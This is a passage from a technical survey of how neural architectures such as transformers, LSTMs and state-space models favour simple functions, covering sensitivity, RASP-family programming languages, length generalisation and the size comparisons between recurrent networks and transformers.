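Peters and colleagues found that the best predictor on noisy inputs is usually less sensitive than the true function. For random functions of n bits, where n is large, the true function has an average sensitivity of 0.5n, while the best predictor's is about 0.43n when each bit has a 10% chance of being flipped and 0.30n when the chance is 25%. Parity is an exception, even though it is highly sensitive. An even number of flips is always more likely than an odd number, so the parity of the noisy string is still the best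 guess. Majority on an odd number of bits is also an exception.

When trained on 2,000 noisy examples of a function that returns the majority value of 5 bits in a 20- or 40-bit input, the median transformer did better than the best of 300 LSTMs at modest noise levels. But on 3,200 random functions that depend on 5 to 8 bits, transformers usually failed to learn the true function, even though their accuracy on noisy data was close to the best possible.

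Those failures are not by themselves evidence of a simplicity bias, because any learner that minimises errors on the noisy data would learn the wrong function. Peters and colleagues therefore constructed a target and a much less sensitive alternative that were almost equally accurate on noisy data. Transformers learned the alternative, while LSTMs memorised the training examples. When the researchers added a reward for high sensitivity to the training objective, transformers could learn the target, but only within a narrow range of reward strengths. The reward did not help when the simpler function was much more accurate on noisy data.

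This is good evidence that the bias can determine which of two nearly equal solutions a network learns. It is weaker evidence about language models, because the experiments used independent flips at fairly high rates, while errors in real text are not independent and may be less common.

### Transformers and fully connected networks on noisy parity

The comparisons with LSTMs don't show how transformers differ from fully connected networks. Paren, whose transformers learned parity more slowly when the data were more varied, compared the two with up to 40% of the training labels wrong. Both did worse with more wrong labels and longer parities. The transformers were less affected by wrong labels but more affected by extra bits, and both differences grew with larger training sets. The fully connected networks often memorised wrong labels. With clean labels, these networks reliably learned parity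 on 16-bit inputs from 8,000 examples and on 22-bit inputs from 80,000.

Paren also trained the networks on data in which five short parities each matched the label 60% of the time and a longer one always matched it. When every training example was new, the fully connected networks did better than they had with a fixed set of 8,000. The transformers often did worse, and they never learned the long parity once it had enough bits. With no simple function that predicted well and no repeated examples to memorise, they sometimes learned almost nothing.

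These results are consistent with transformers having a stronger bias towards simple functions, but the different training settings may also contribute. Only the transformers were trained with weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units), both of which discourage memorisation.

### Parity under three measures

Lempel-Ziv complexity, DNF length and sensitivity treat parity differently. For functions of seven bits, with the truth table in numerical order, they give these values:

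| Function | Lempel-Ziv complexity | Shortest DNF | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy x1 | 21 bits | 1 literal | 1 |
| Majority | 70 bits | 140 literals | 2.2 |
| Parity | 91 bits | 448 literals | 7 |

Parity has a lower Lempel-Ziv complexity than a typical function, since a table with no pattern scores about 140 bits. Its truth table is very regular because the second half is the first half with every output flipped. However, its sensitivity is twice the typical value of 3.5. Lempel-Ziv complexity measures how regular the list of outputs is, while sensitivity measures how many input bits the output depends on at once. Only high sensitivity makes a function hard for attention, so a short program for parity doesn't help a transformer learn it.

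DNF length also ranks parity as the most complex function, but it exaggerates the complexity of majority. For 21 bits, the shortest DNF has about 3.9 million literals for majority and about 22 million for parity, while their sensitivities are 3.7 and 21. Transformers learn majority, and Altabaa and colleagues found that they can apply it to longer strings than they were trained on. A DNF must list the combinations of bits that form a majority, whereas attention can average the bits.

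For most functions, the measures are harder to tell apart. When Bhattamishra and colleagues sampled random networks on seven bits, sensitivity and DNF length were strongly correlated. Sensitivity also does not capture much of what makes a task hard for a transformer, such as finding the relevant positions. Altabaa and colleagues compared it with six other theories of what transformers can do, and none predicted all the successes and failures they observed.

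## RASP: a programming language for transformers

A function's sensitivity does not depend on the steps a transformer takes to compute it. Another way to find out which functions a transformer makes simple is to design a programming language whose instructions match the transformer's operations and see which functions have short programs. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduces such a language, called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing).

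Every sequence in a RASP program is as long as the input. The program starts with the input symbols and their positions, numbered from 0, and builds new sequences with these operations:

- An element-wise operation does the same calculation at each position. Adding 2 to [1, 2, 3] gives [3, 4, 5]. It corresponds to the fully connected part of a transformer layer, which also processes each position separately.
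- Select compares positions in pairs. For each position, it marks all the positions that pass a test, such as "has the same symbol" or "comes earlier". The marks correspond to a pattern of attention weights.
- Aggregate averages a sequence over the marked positions. If a position has marked the values 10 and 20, it receives 15. This corresponds to the weighted average that attention takes.

Most transformers compute several such averages in parallel in each layer. An attention head computes each average, using its own query, key and value matrices. In RASP, a select followed by an aggregate describes one head, and information can move between positions only through these two operations. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

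### Counting the letters of "hello"

The histogram program replaces each letter of a word with the number of times it occurs, so "hello" becomes [1, 1, 2, 2, 1]. For each letter, it first marks all positions with the same letter. It then has to count the marks, but attention can't do this directly because it takes averages, and the average of any number of 1s is 1. Weiss and colleagues solve this by writing a 1 at position 0 and a 0 everywhere else. If every position includes position 0 in its average, the result is 1 divided by the number of positions averaged.

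| Line | h | e | l | l | o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mark positions with the same letter | 0 | 1 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 4 |
| 2. Mark position 0 as well | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 2, 3 | 0, 2, 3 | 0, 4 |
| 3. Write 1 at position 0 and 0 elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Average line 3 over the marks in line 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 5. Divide 1 by line 4, then subtract 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 6. Write 1 if line 1 marks position 0, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
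| 7. Add lines 5 and 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Line 5 subtracts position 0 from every count. That is wrong for h, because position 0 contains an h, so line 6 adds it back. Lines 4 and 6 each need their own head because they use different marks, and the other calculations are element-wise, so the whole program fits into one layer with two heads.

If every input begins with the same extra symbol, position 0 never matches a letter. Line 6 is then unnecessary, and one head is enough. Weiss and colleagues suggest this may be one reason attention heads in language models often focus on separator symbols.

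### From programs to layers and weights

Each aggregate becomes a head in a layer after the ones that produce its inputs. The number of layers depends on how deeply a program nests its aggregates, and the number of heads depends on how many different selections it makes at the same level. Reversing a word takes one line of RASP, in which each position selects the position the same distance from the other end. But that line uses the length of the word, which another aggregate has to compute first, so the program needs two layers.

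Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the sizes they had predicted from their RASP programs, on eight tasks with sequences of up to 100 symbols. On seven of the tasks, the best network's accuracy was above 99.5%. When they removed one layer, average accuracy on reversal fell from 99.9% to 23.1%. On a double histogram, which counts how many different symbols share each symbol's frequency, it fell from 99.0% to 40.5%.

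Accuracy on sorting fell only from 99.8% to 99.0% in the smaller network. The two-layer RASP program for sorting counts how many symbols should come before each one, then moves each symbol to its place. The smaller network appeared to count how often each symbol occurred and work out the sorted sequence from the totals. A RASP program therefore gives only an upper bound on the size of network a task needs, because the person writing it may miss a smaller solution.

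Their compiler calculates the number of layers and heads but not the weights. *Tracr* (Lindner et al., 2023) describes a compiler that also produces the weights. In the compiled transformer, the vector at each position stores the values of the program's sequences at that position.

A transformer's weights can carry out a select that matches equal letters. Suppose each position's vector has one entry per letter, with a 1 for the letter at that position and 0 for the others. The query and key matrices can copy these entries and scale them so that two equal letters get a score of 20 and two different letters get a score of 0. After the softmax, a matching position has about 485 million (e^20) times the weight of a non-matching one, so the head averages almost exactly over the matches.

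### The RASP-L conjecture

A RASP program works on inputs of any length, so a transformer that learned one from short inputs should also solve longer ones, an ability called length generalisation. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) used this idea in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* to predict the tasks on which transformers generalise to longer inputs.

RASP includes programs that transformers can represent but not easily learn. It allows any element-wise function and any arithmetic on positions. Halving a position number, for example, may require different weights for each input length. RASP-L is therefore a more restricted version of the language. It limits values to small whole numbers, and its programs can compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but can't do other arithmetic on positions. RASP-L also lets a head take a minimum or maximum, and each position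 can use only itself and earlier positions, as in language models that predict the next symbol.

In their RASP-L conjecture, Zhou and colleagues propose that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy is likely to generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. The training data must also be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fails on longer inputs. They base the conjecture on the idea that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the data, which is a simplicity bias measured by program length. They offer this idea as a toy model and do not claim that the trained weights resemble a compiled program.

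They trained transformers on four tasks for which they could write a simple RASP-L program and three for which they couldn't:

| Task | Simple RASP-L program? | Results on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Yes | Nearly perfect at twice the training length |
| Find the most frequent symbol | Yes | Median accuracy of 50% at length 60 after training on lengths up to 10 |
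| Sort | Yes | Good at length 50 after training on lengths up to 35 |
| Copy a sequence without repeated symbols | Yes | Perfect at length 50 after training on lengths up to 40 |
| Copy a sequence of two repeating symbols | None found | Failure |
| Add two numbers | None found | No better than chance with 5 or more extra symbols |
| Parity | None found | No better than chance with 5 or more extra symbols |

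In RASP-L, copying the input is simple only if every symbol is different, whereas in most programming languages the copying program is equally short whether or not symbols repeat. The RASP-L program finds the earlier occurrence of the symbol it has just written and outputs the symbol that followed it. Researchers call an attention head that does this an induction head, and transformers learn such heads reliably. If the input consists of many a's and b's, the last symbol written has many earlier occurrences, and finding the right one requires the kind of position arithmetic that RASP-L rules out.

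### Changing a task to shorten its program

The conjecture also predicts that rewriting a task so that it has a shorter program should improve length generalisation. Zhou and colleagues tested this on addition by putting a matching label before each digit and writing the answer backwards, so that 54 + 37 = 91 became a5b4 + a3b7 > b1a9. The labels let the model pair digits by searching for the same label instead of calculating their positions. Because the answer starts with the last digit, each carry depends only on the previous step.

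After training on numbers with more than 40 digits, most networks could add 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when a carry ran through every digit. Networks that wrote the answer in the usual order failed on these long carries. Their task also has a RASP-L program, but a much longer one. These networks succeeded once the training data included carry chains of all lengths, as the condition about varied data predicts.

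For parity, the researchers added labels and a scratchpad on which the network wrote the running parity after each 1. All the networks trained on up to 40 bits then had perfect accuracy on 50 bits. But one scratchpad for finding the most frequent symbol lowered accuracy and slowed training. It looked natural for the task, but it needed a more complicated RASP-L program.

In another experiment, a transformer learned the AND of 20 bits from examples in which the last five bits were always 1. Ignoring those bits would also have fit the examples, but the trained network gave the right answer on every test in which one of them was 0. This contradicts an earlier theory that transformers learn the lowest-degree polynomial that fits, which predicts that the network would ignore the last five bits. In RASP-L, searching the whole input for a 0 takes one line, and leaving out the last five bits takes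 extra code. Average sensitivity also ranks the AND of all 20 bits as simpler than the AND of the first 15, so the result doesn't favour RASP-L over that measure.

The conjecture's main weakness is that it relies on people to find the programs. A task counts as hard if nobody has written a short program for it, and Zhou and colleagues expect that finding the shortest one is usually intractable. They also chose RASP-L's restrictions to match what transformers seem able to learn, so the conjecture's success on familiar tasks such as parity is weaker evidence than its success with the new formats. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether short programs are easy to learn, because a large transformer with random weights mixes many computations and may not find the useful one.

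### C-RASP and the formal version

Proving that a task has no program requires a more exactly defined language. Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced C-RASP, or counting RASP, in 2024, and Huang and colleagues used it to turn the conjecture into a theorem. A C-RASP program evaluates true-or-false statements at each position, counts how many positions so far satisfy a statement, adds and subtracts these counts, and compares the results with constants. Another variant, B-RASP, uses heads that pick out a single position instead of counting.

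*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) gives a program that checks whether brackets balance and never nest more than four deep. At each position, the program subtracts the number of closing brackets so far from the number of opening ones. The string is valid if this difference stays between 0 and 4 and ends at 0. For `(())` the differences are 1, 2, 1 and 0, so the program accepts it. For `())(` they are 1, 0, −1 and 0, so the program rejects it even though it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets.

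Attention is well suited to such comparisons because the larger count always has the larger average. But Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program can compute parity or solve the flip-flop task, in which the answer depends on the last relevant symbol, however long ago it appeared.

Their positive result concerns an idealised learner, which Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) describe in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*. The learner is given inputs up to some length. It considers only transformers that fit all of these inputs, treat positions according to their distance from each other, and ignore position beyond a certain distance. It picks one using a penalty that favours simple models. If a C-RASP program solves the task, the transformer it picks generalises to longer inputs once the training inputs are long enough. Gradient descent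 has no such guarantee, but in experiments transformers tend to generalise on tasks with a C-RASP program and fail on tasks that provably have none.

*On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small change to a task can determine whether it has a C-RASP program. In one example, each action adds a ball of some colour to a bag or removes all balls of that colour. Suppose the bag starts empty, and the rules allow adding a colour only when it is absent and removing it only when it is present. The bag then contains red exactly when red has been added more times than removed, which C-RASP can check by counting. Without those rules, whether the bag contains red depends only on the last action that affected red. This is the flip-flop task, which has no C-RASP program. The paper's experiments with transformers agreed with the theory.

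### How long the training inputs must be

Huang and colleagues' theorem does not specify how long the training inputs have to be. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, studied a learner that sees the correct answer for every string up to length N and picks the simplest hypothesis that fits. They asked how large N must be for this learner to be right at every length.

The answer depends on the language that defines "simplest". For finite automata, which read one symbol at a time and move between a fixed number of states, N = 2c − 2 is enough if the target needs c states. Parity needs two states, so a learner that picks the smallest automaton that fits its data can learn parity at every length from the seven strings of at most two bits, including the empty string. For C-RASP programs with one layer, a sufficient N grows as T², where T limits the size of the constants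 in the program. For a class of two-layer programs with K heads, it grows as T raised to a power proportional to K.

Yang and colleagues proved that C-RASP in general has no such formula, even for programs with two layers. Their proof uses equations with whole-number unknowns, such as x + y = z. A string can represent a possible solution through its symbol counts, so xxyyyzzzzz represents x = 2, y = 3 and z = 5. C-RASP can check sums by comparing counts, and products by nesting one count inside another. So for any system of such equations, there is a C-RASP program that accepts at least one string exactly when the system has a solution.

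A bound on N would limit how long the shortest accepted string can be. If an algorithm could calculate that bound, we could test every string up to that length to find out whether any given system of equations has a solution. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can do this for every system, so no algorithm can calculate the bound. This is a worst-case result and doesn't mean ordinary tasks require enormous inputs. Majority, for example, has a one-layer program, so the T² bound applies.

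Yang and colleagues also found that one fragment of C-RASP, called C-RASP+, does have a bound. Its programs can add counts but not subtract them. They can check whether a string has at least 1,000 a's, but not whether a string of any length has more a's than b's. C-RASP+ expresses exactly the tasks that transformers can solve if they store all numbers with a fixed number of bits, as real hardware does. For C-RASP+ programs, an N that is exponential in the size of the program is always enough and sometimes necessary.

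Even this bound allows an enormous training set, because the number of possible strings is itself exponential in N. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (September 2026), Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues proved that the learner needs only strings with a short compressed description, such as "ab repeated 1,000 times, then c". This makes the number of examples exponential in the size of the program instead of doubly exponential. The result covers C-RASP+ and one-layer C-RASP.

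It also helps to explain an apparent counterexample. If strings contain at most 50 a's, C-RASP can check whether the number of a's is even by testing for each of the 26 even numbers from 0 to 50. The theory then predicts length generalisation, but transformers fail on this task too. Zetzsche and colleagues point out that the number of tests grows in proportion to k, the limit on the number of a's, so their bound on the number of examples is exponential in k. Testing whether a string has more than k a's takes one comparison, and writing down k takes about log2 k bits, so the bound for this task is polynomial in k. In their experiments, transformers generalised much better on this second task. The explanation is plausible but not proven, because an upper bound does not show that the parity task needs so many examples.

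### Program size and network size

C-RASP also relates the size of a program to the size of a network. The number of layers equals the depth to which the program nests its counts. In *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026) construct networks in which each position's vector has two entries per program variable, plus a constant number of others. For a nine-variable program that recognizes balanced brackets, this gives vectors with 18 entries plus the constant. This is an upper bound on the width needed, since a network might store several variables in overlapping directions of a shorter vector.

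The researchers then asked how many examples a much larger transformer needs to learn such a program. In their argument, which resembles Madhow and Wang's proof for random search, the small network inside the large one is the transformer that runs the program. For a transformer with L layers and vectors of length d, the number of examples grows in proportion to Ld, whereas a bound based on the total number of weights would grow as Ld².

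This result, from July 2026, connects program size to learning more directly than the earlier theorems do, but only for a learner that uses random search and is tested on inputs from the same distribution as its training inputs. It therefore does not show that a short program leads to length generalisation or that gradient descent would find such a program.

### Whether RASP is the transformer's own language

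RASP and its variants come closer than DNF or Lempel-Ziv complexity to a description language for transformers, because their measures of program size correspond to layers, heads and vector entries. But a program's length depends on which operations the designers include. Zetzsche and colleagues compare C-RASP+ with a temporal logic that can express exactly the same tasks. To recognise a string of exactly 1,000 a's, the logic needs formulas nested 1,000 deep, which would suggest a transformer with 1,000 layers. C-RASP+ needs only one level of counting for the same task, and experiments confirm that one layer is enough. It took these experiments to show that counting is the better choice of basic operation here.

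Transformers can receive positional information in several ways or not at all. Theorists use plain C-RASP for networks without it and an extended version for networks with it. Symbols can also serve as positions, as the labels did in Zhou and colleagues' addition task. Kraus and colleagues proved that transformers with a fixed alphabet have no guarantee of length generalisation on some computable tasks, even if they write out intermediate steps. But transformers can learn to simulate any computer program, with guaranteed length generalisation, if the alphabet can grow with the input so that every memory location has its own label, and if the intermediate steps record each change in value.

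Small changes to the architecture can also change the language. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) gives programs for copying, parity and addition that repeat a RASP-L step as many times as the input requires. Transformers that could repeat their layers in this way generalised to longer inputs better than the baseline methods.

Other computations are easy for transformers but awkward to write in RASP. A RASP head either selects a position or ignores it, whereas real attention weights can take any value between 0 and 1. Zhou and colleagues note that RASP is poorly suited to numerical methods such as linear regression. Adding modulo 113 by combining cosines, as one transformer learned to do, is probably another example. A single transformer layer can run several lines of RASP-L at once, so the number of lines is only a rough measure of the computation a program requires.

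A transformer trained on a task that has a short RASP program may not learn that program. Weiss and colleagues compared the attention patterns of their trained networks with those of the programs and found a full match only for the histogram task with an extra starting symbol. In the network that reversed words, the second layer selected the opposite position, as in the program, but the first layer focused mostly on the end of the word instead of averaging over all positions to find the length. On three harder tasks, networks trained to reproduce the programs' attention patterns as well as the task itself reached at least 99% accuracy. Transformers can therefore run these programs, but training on the task alone often leads to a different solution.

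A method for translating weights back into RASP would show more directly how often trained transformers contain such programs. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) studies this problem using compiled transformers, for which the translation can be checked against the original program. A method that works on these may still fail on trained networks, whose weights may not correspond to any short program.

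## What recurrence makes cheap, and how sizes compare with transformers

Unlike a RASP program, a recurrent network is built around a loop. Its memory, called the state, is a list of D numbers. At each symbol of the input, it applies the same function g, with the same weights, to the old state and the new symbol:

h_t = g(h_(t−1), x_t).

The answer depends on the final state. Longer inputs take more steps but no more weights.

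Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, so a recurrent network with D units of k bits each is a finite automaton with up to 2^(kD) states. Ten 8-bit units allow about 10^24 states, so a small network can describe an automaton too large to write out as a table.

For parity, the two states are "even" and "odd". A 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it alone, so the string 10110 takes the automaton from "even" through odd, odd, even, odd and odd. Two ReLU units can do the same. If h is the parity so far and x is the next bit, the new parity is

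ReLU(h − x) + ReLU(x − h).

This takes six weights for strings of any length, whereas the earlier network with one hidden layer needed n² weights for n bits. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) examined the states of a recurrent network trained on parity and found four clusters, one for each combination of the parity so far and the last symbol.

Recurrence is less suited to looking things up. Suppose the input lists 1,000 bits, each with its own label, then gives one of the labels, and the network must output the matching bit. Because the label comes after the list, the network needs a different state for each of the 2^1000 possible lists, or 1,000 bits of state. A transformer keeps the whole list available, and one attention head can find the matching label.

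### State-space models

Recurrent networks are slow to train on long sequences because each step has to wait for the one before. State-space models avoid this with a simpler update. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, write it as

h_t = A(x_t) h_(t−1) + B(x_t),

where A(x_t), the gate, multiplies each number in the state separately. Two such updates in a row still amount to one multiplication and one addition. A computer can therefore combine many updates in parallel before it knows the state.

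The gate can easily store or erase information. In the flip-flop task, which has no C-RASP program, the network has to recall the last bit it was told to write. A gate value of 0 erases the old bit when a new one arrives, and a value of 1 keeps the bit the rest of the time. Mamba, a recent state-space model, made no errors on this task after about 1,400 training steps. In an earlier study, an LSTM needed about 500 steps, and transformers still made occasional mistakes after 10,000.

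Parity would also be easy with a gate of −1 for each 1 and a gate of 1 for each 0, because the sign of the state would record the parity. But Mamba's gates can't be negative. Sarrof and colleagues proved that no state-space model with this restriction can recognise parity at every length with finite precision. Their proof uses strings of 1s, where every step applies the same update. With a gate of 0.5 and an increment of 1, for example, a state that starts at 0 goes to 1, 1.5 and 1.75 and approaches 2, so odd and even lengths become indistinguishable. A gate of 1 lets the state count the 1s, but the rest of the layer then has to separate odd from even counts of any size.

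A language is a set of strings, and it is regular if a finite automaton can recognise it. A regular language is star-free if recognising it never requires counting modulo some number. With finite precision, state-space models with non-negative gates can model a regular language if and only if it is star-free.

Sarrof and colleagues tested Mamba on 27 languages, training on strings of up to 50 symbols and testing on strings of up to 100. Mamba learned all 11 star-free languages and generalised perfectly to the longer strings, but did poorly on the seven regular languages that are not star-free. It also learned nine languages that require unbounded counting, though transformers generalised better to longer strings on these. In an earlier study of the same 27 languages, LSTMs succeeded on all of them and transformers had mixed results.

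### Counting to 2^(2^N) with attention

Two architectures can recognise the same language at very different sizes. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, define the size of a network or automaton as the length of its shortest binary encoding. For recurrent networks, they also count every bit of precision, so that a large memory stored in a few very precise numbers adds to the size. Their transformers use an idealised form of attention in which each position attends only to the highest-scoring position, with ties going to the leftmost or the rightmost.

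Consider strings such as

0000a#0001b#0010a#…#1111b#

in which a four-bit number counts up from 0 to 15. At each #, an attention head can find the previous # and compare the four bits before it with the four bits before the current one. The rest of the layer checks that the number has gone up by one. The transformer accepts only strings that complete the count, which takes 16 blocks of six symbols. With N bits instead of four, the transformer's size grows only polynomially, but the shortest string it accepts has 2^N blocks.

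These 2^N blocks form one row of a table, where each block's number is the column label and its letter is the content of the cell. After the last number, the count restarts and a new row begins. A head can find the most recent block with the same number, which is the cell directly above, so the transformer can check every row against the previous one. Bergsträßer and colleagues use the rows to record the steps of a machine that counts in binary with 2^N digits. This count has 2^(2^N) values, so the shortest string that the transformer accepts has at least that many rows.

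An automaton cannot recognise this language with few states. If an accepted string is at least as long as the number of states, the automaton must visit some state twice. Cutting out the symbols between the two visits gives a shorter string that it also accepts. The shortest accepted string is therefore shorter than the number of states, so the automaton needs more than 2^(2^N) states. A recurrent network has at most 2^(kD) states, so kD must be greater than 2^N. For N = 20, that is more than a million bits of state.

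The transformer is therefore exponentially smaller than any recurrent network for these languages and doubly exponentially smaller than any automaton. As in the lookup example, the recurrent network needs the extra size for memory, because it has to store a whole row while it reads the next one.

These languages are very unlike the data networks process in practice. For N = 10, the shortest accepted string has more than 10^308 symbols, so an automaton that rejected everything would be correct on every string short enough to write down. The theorem also concerns how small a network can be, not what training produces. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open whether transformers can learn such compact solutions, and whether the same gaps hold for the softmax attention that real transformers use.

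Compact descriptions are also hard to analyse. Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, deciding whether one of their transformers accepts any string at all can take doubly exponential time. The same question takes polynomial time for a finite automaton.

### Regular languages that transformers cannot recognise

Recurrent networks can also have the advantage. A two-state automaton can recognise the strings that consist of an even number of a's and nothing else, and so can a recurrent network with one bit of state. But this language is not star-free, and no fixed-precision transformer of any size can recognise it at every length. Bergsträßer and colleagues note that fixed-precision recurrent networks can recognise all regular languages, while fixed-precision transformers can recognise only some.

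| Language | Finite automaton | Recurrent network | Fixed-precision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of a's | 2 states | 1 bit of state | impossible |
| Table of counters, N = 20 | more than 2^1,048,576 states | more than 1,048,576 bits of state | polynomial in N |

Therefore, no constant bounds the difference in size between the smallest recurrent network and the smallest transformer for the same function, in either direction. The invariance theorem doesn't apply here, because neither architecture is universal at fixed precision.

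State-space models with non-negative gates and fixed precision can recognise the star-free regular languages, the same ones as transformers with this idealised attention. But because they are recurrent networks with a limited state, they can need to be exponentially larger than the transformers to recognise some of these languages.

### Shallow shortcuts to automata

The impossibility result applies to a single transformer that must handle every length. If the length T is fixed, a transformer can imitate any finite automaton. One layer per symbol is enough, but Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) found much shallower solutions in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*. They call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than T.

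One shortcut treats each symbol as a function from old states to new ones. In parity, for example, a 1 means "flip" and a 0 means "keep". A layer can combine neighbouring functions in pairs, so two flips become a keep, and the next layer combines the results. For 1,000 symbols, this takes about ten layers instead of 1,000 steps. It works for any automaton, because combining two functions doesn't require knowing the current state.

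Many automata have even shallower shortcuts. For parity, a single layer that counts the 1s is enough. Liu and colleagues extended this to a large class of automata, using a theorem by Krohn and Rhodes to break each one into modular counters and resettable memory units. The number of layers depends on the automaton but not on T, although the width can grow with T. Their construction doesn't cover some automata, such as one that tracks even rearrangements of five objects. A transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width could simulate that automaton only if a widely believed conjecture about circuits were false.

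Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. Training was unstable, but the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on every automaton, including parity. The training data included the correct state after every symbol, which probably made parity easier to learn than in the experiments that gave only the final answer. When they hid most of the states for a more complex automaton, transformers often failed to find a good solution, while LSTMs still did well.

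The shortcuts also failed on unfamiliar data. A transformer that counts the 1s has to learn separately which counts are odd, so it can make errors on counts it has rarely seen. Accuracy on parity fell when the test strings had unusually many or few 1s, and fell sharply on longer strings. LSTMs made no errors in either case, and neither did transformers that wrote out each state on a scratchpad and paid more attention to recent positions, which made them work like recurrent networks.

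### Rules that the data leave open

Theorems about size don't determine which rule a network will learn when several fit the data. Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, tested this with tiny training sets. They used LSTMs with and without attention, convolutional networks and transformers, all of which read one sequence and write another. There were four tasks:

- The network sees one example, in which a number of a's becomes the same number of b's. It can learn to count, or memorise that output and give it for every input.
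- The network sees one example, in which the output is twice as long as the input. It can learn to double the length, to add a fixed number, or to memorise the output.
- The network sees strings such as aaaabaaaa, for which the answer is b. It can learn to give the middle symbol (a hierarchical rule) or the fifth symbol (a linear rule).
- The network learns an output for each of 40 symbols, and sees the word "thrice" before some of them, which repeats the output three times. For the other symbols, it can apply "thrice" or ignore it.

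The researchers used description length to measure which rule each network favoured. After training a network on the ambiguous examples, they gradually revealed the answers that a particular rule would give, retraining the network as they went, and added up its log loss in bits. A lower total meant a stronger bias towards that rule. After training on one example with 40 a's, LSTMs without attention favoured counting, with an average total of about 0.01 bits, compared with 141 for memorisation. Transformers favoured memorisation, with totals of at most about 16 bits, compared with at least 163 for counting.

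| Task | LSTM | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count or memorise | Count, if the example has at least 20 a's | Memorise | Memorise |
| Double, add or memorise | Double for 15 or 20 a's, add for 10 | Memorise | Memorise |
| Middle or fifth symbol | Middle | Fifth | Middle |
| Apply or ignore "thrice" | Ignore; with attention, apply after 36 examples | Apply after 24 examples | Ignore |

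The LSTM's preference for counting fits its design, since part of its state can grow without limit and serve as a counter. Other preferences were weaker than they appear in the table. Only 5% of LSTMs without attention and 30% of those with attention followed the middle-symbol rule perfectly, compared with 69% of transformers. The preferred rule could also change with the length of the example, so an architecture doesn't have one fixed ranking of rules.

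McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, tested whether neural networks learn hierarchical or linear rules from English sentences. English speakers turn "your zebras that don't dance do chuckle" into a question by following a hierarchical rule, which moves the main verb's auxiliary, "do", to the front. A linear rule would move the first auxiliary, "don't". The training sentences fitted both rules.

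LSTMs almost always moved the first auxiliary. GRUs, a similar recurrent network, moved the main auxiliary 78% of the time with one form of attention, but only 17% with another and 1% with none. One reason may be that a GRU keeps the numbers in its state between −1 and 1, which makes it harder to count positions. When McCoy and colleagues limited the LSTM's state in the same way, it moved the main auxiliary 43% of the time, up from 5%.

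These answers did not reflect a general preference for hierarchy. In a second task, networks had to put "my zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. The verb should agree with "zebra", but every network that read the words in order, GRUs included, usually made it agree with the nearest noun, "yaks". Only a network whose connections matched the correct grammatical tree of each sentence followed the hierarchical rule in both tasks, 99% and 94% of the time. With incorrect trees, the figures fell to 5% and 7%. Marking the correct trees with brackets in the text did not give a sequential GRU a hierarchical preference. The tree network's structure made it favor hierarchical rules, but it learned linear rules just as well when the training data clearly supported them.

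Kharitonov and Chaabouni suggest that dropout explains why their LSTMs favoured the hierarchical rule and those of McCoy and colleagues did not. They used a dropout rate of 50%, compared with 10% in the English experiments, and found that their own networks leaned more towards the linear rule with less dropout. This is plausible, but the tasks also differed greatly. Later work suggests that the training data matters too. Mueller and colleagues reported in 2022 that pre-training gives sequence-to-sequence networks a hierarchical bias, a result that *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (2024) cites.

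### Memory and the Chomsky hierarchy

The Chomsky hierarchy classifies languages by the memory needed to recognise them. Regular languages need only a fixed number of states. Context-free languages also need a stack, from which a machine can read only the most recently stored item. Context-sensitive languages need a tape that the machine can read and write anywhere, with a length limited by the length of the input.

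Delétang and colleagues tested whether this classification predicts length generalisation. They trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks with sequences of up to 40 symbols, then tested them on sequences of 41 to 500. Some of their recurrent networks had an added stack or tape. The table gives the best percentage accuracy on four of the tasks. Guessing would score 20 on sorting and 50 on the other three.

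| Task | Recurrent | LSTM | Transformer | With stack | With tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity (regular) | 100 | 100 | 52 | 100 | 100 |
| Reverse a string (context-free) | 62 | 61 | 62 | 100 | 100 |
| Repeat a string twice (context-sensitive) | 50 | 58 | 53 | 53 | 100 |
| Sort symbols (context-sensitive) | 28 | 99 | 92 | 78 | 71 |

The hierarchy predicted fairly well how simple recurrent networks and those with added memory would perform. It did not predict the results for transformers, which failed on parity, a task near the bottom of the hierarchy, but could sort, a task near the top. Sorting a few kinds of symbols only requires counting each kind, which attention and LSTMs both do easily. In later tests by Sarrof and colleagues, Mamba learned some regular languages perfectly and failed on others, which also shows that the hierarchy is too coarse.

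These scores reflect one training setup as well as the architecture. Delétang and colleagues think the transformers failed on longer strings partly because their positional encodings took values not seen in training. The RASP-L experiments showed that presenting a task differently can also help.

### Training for the shortest description

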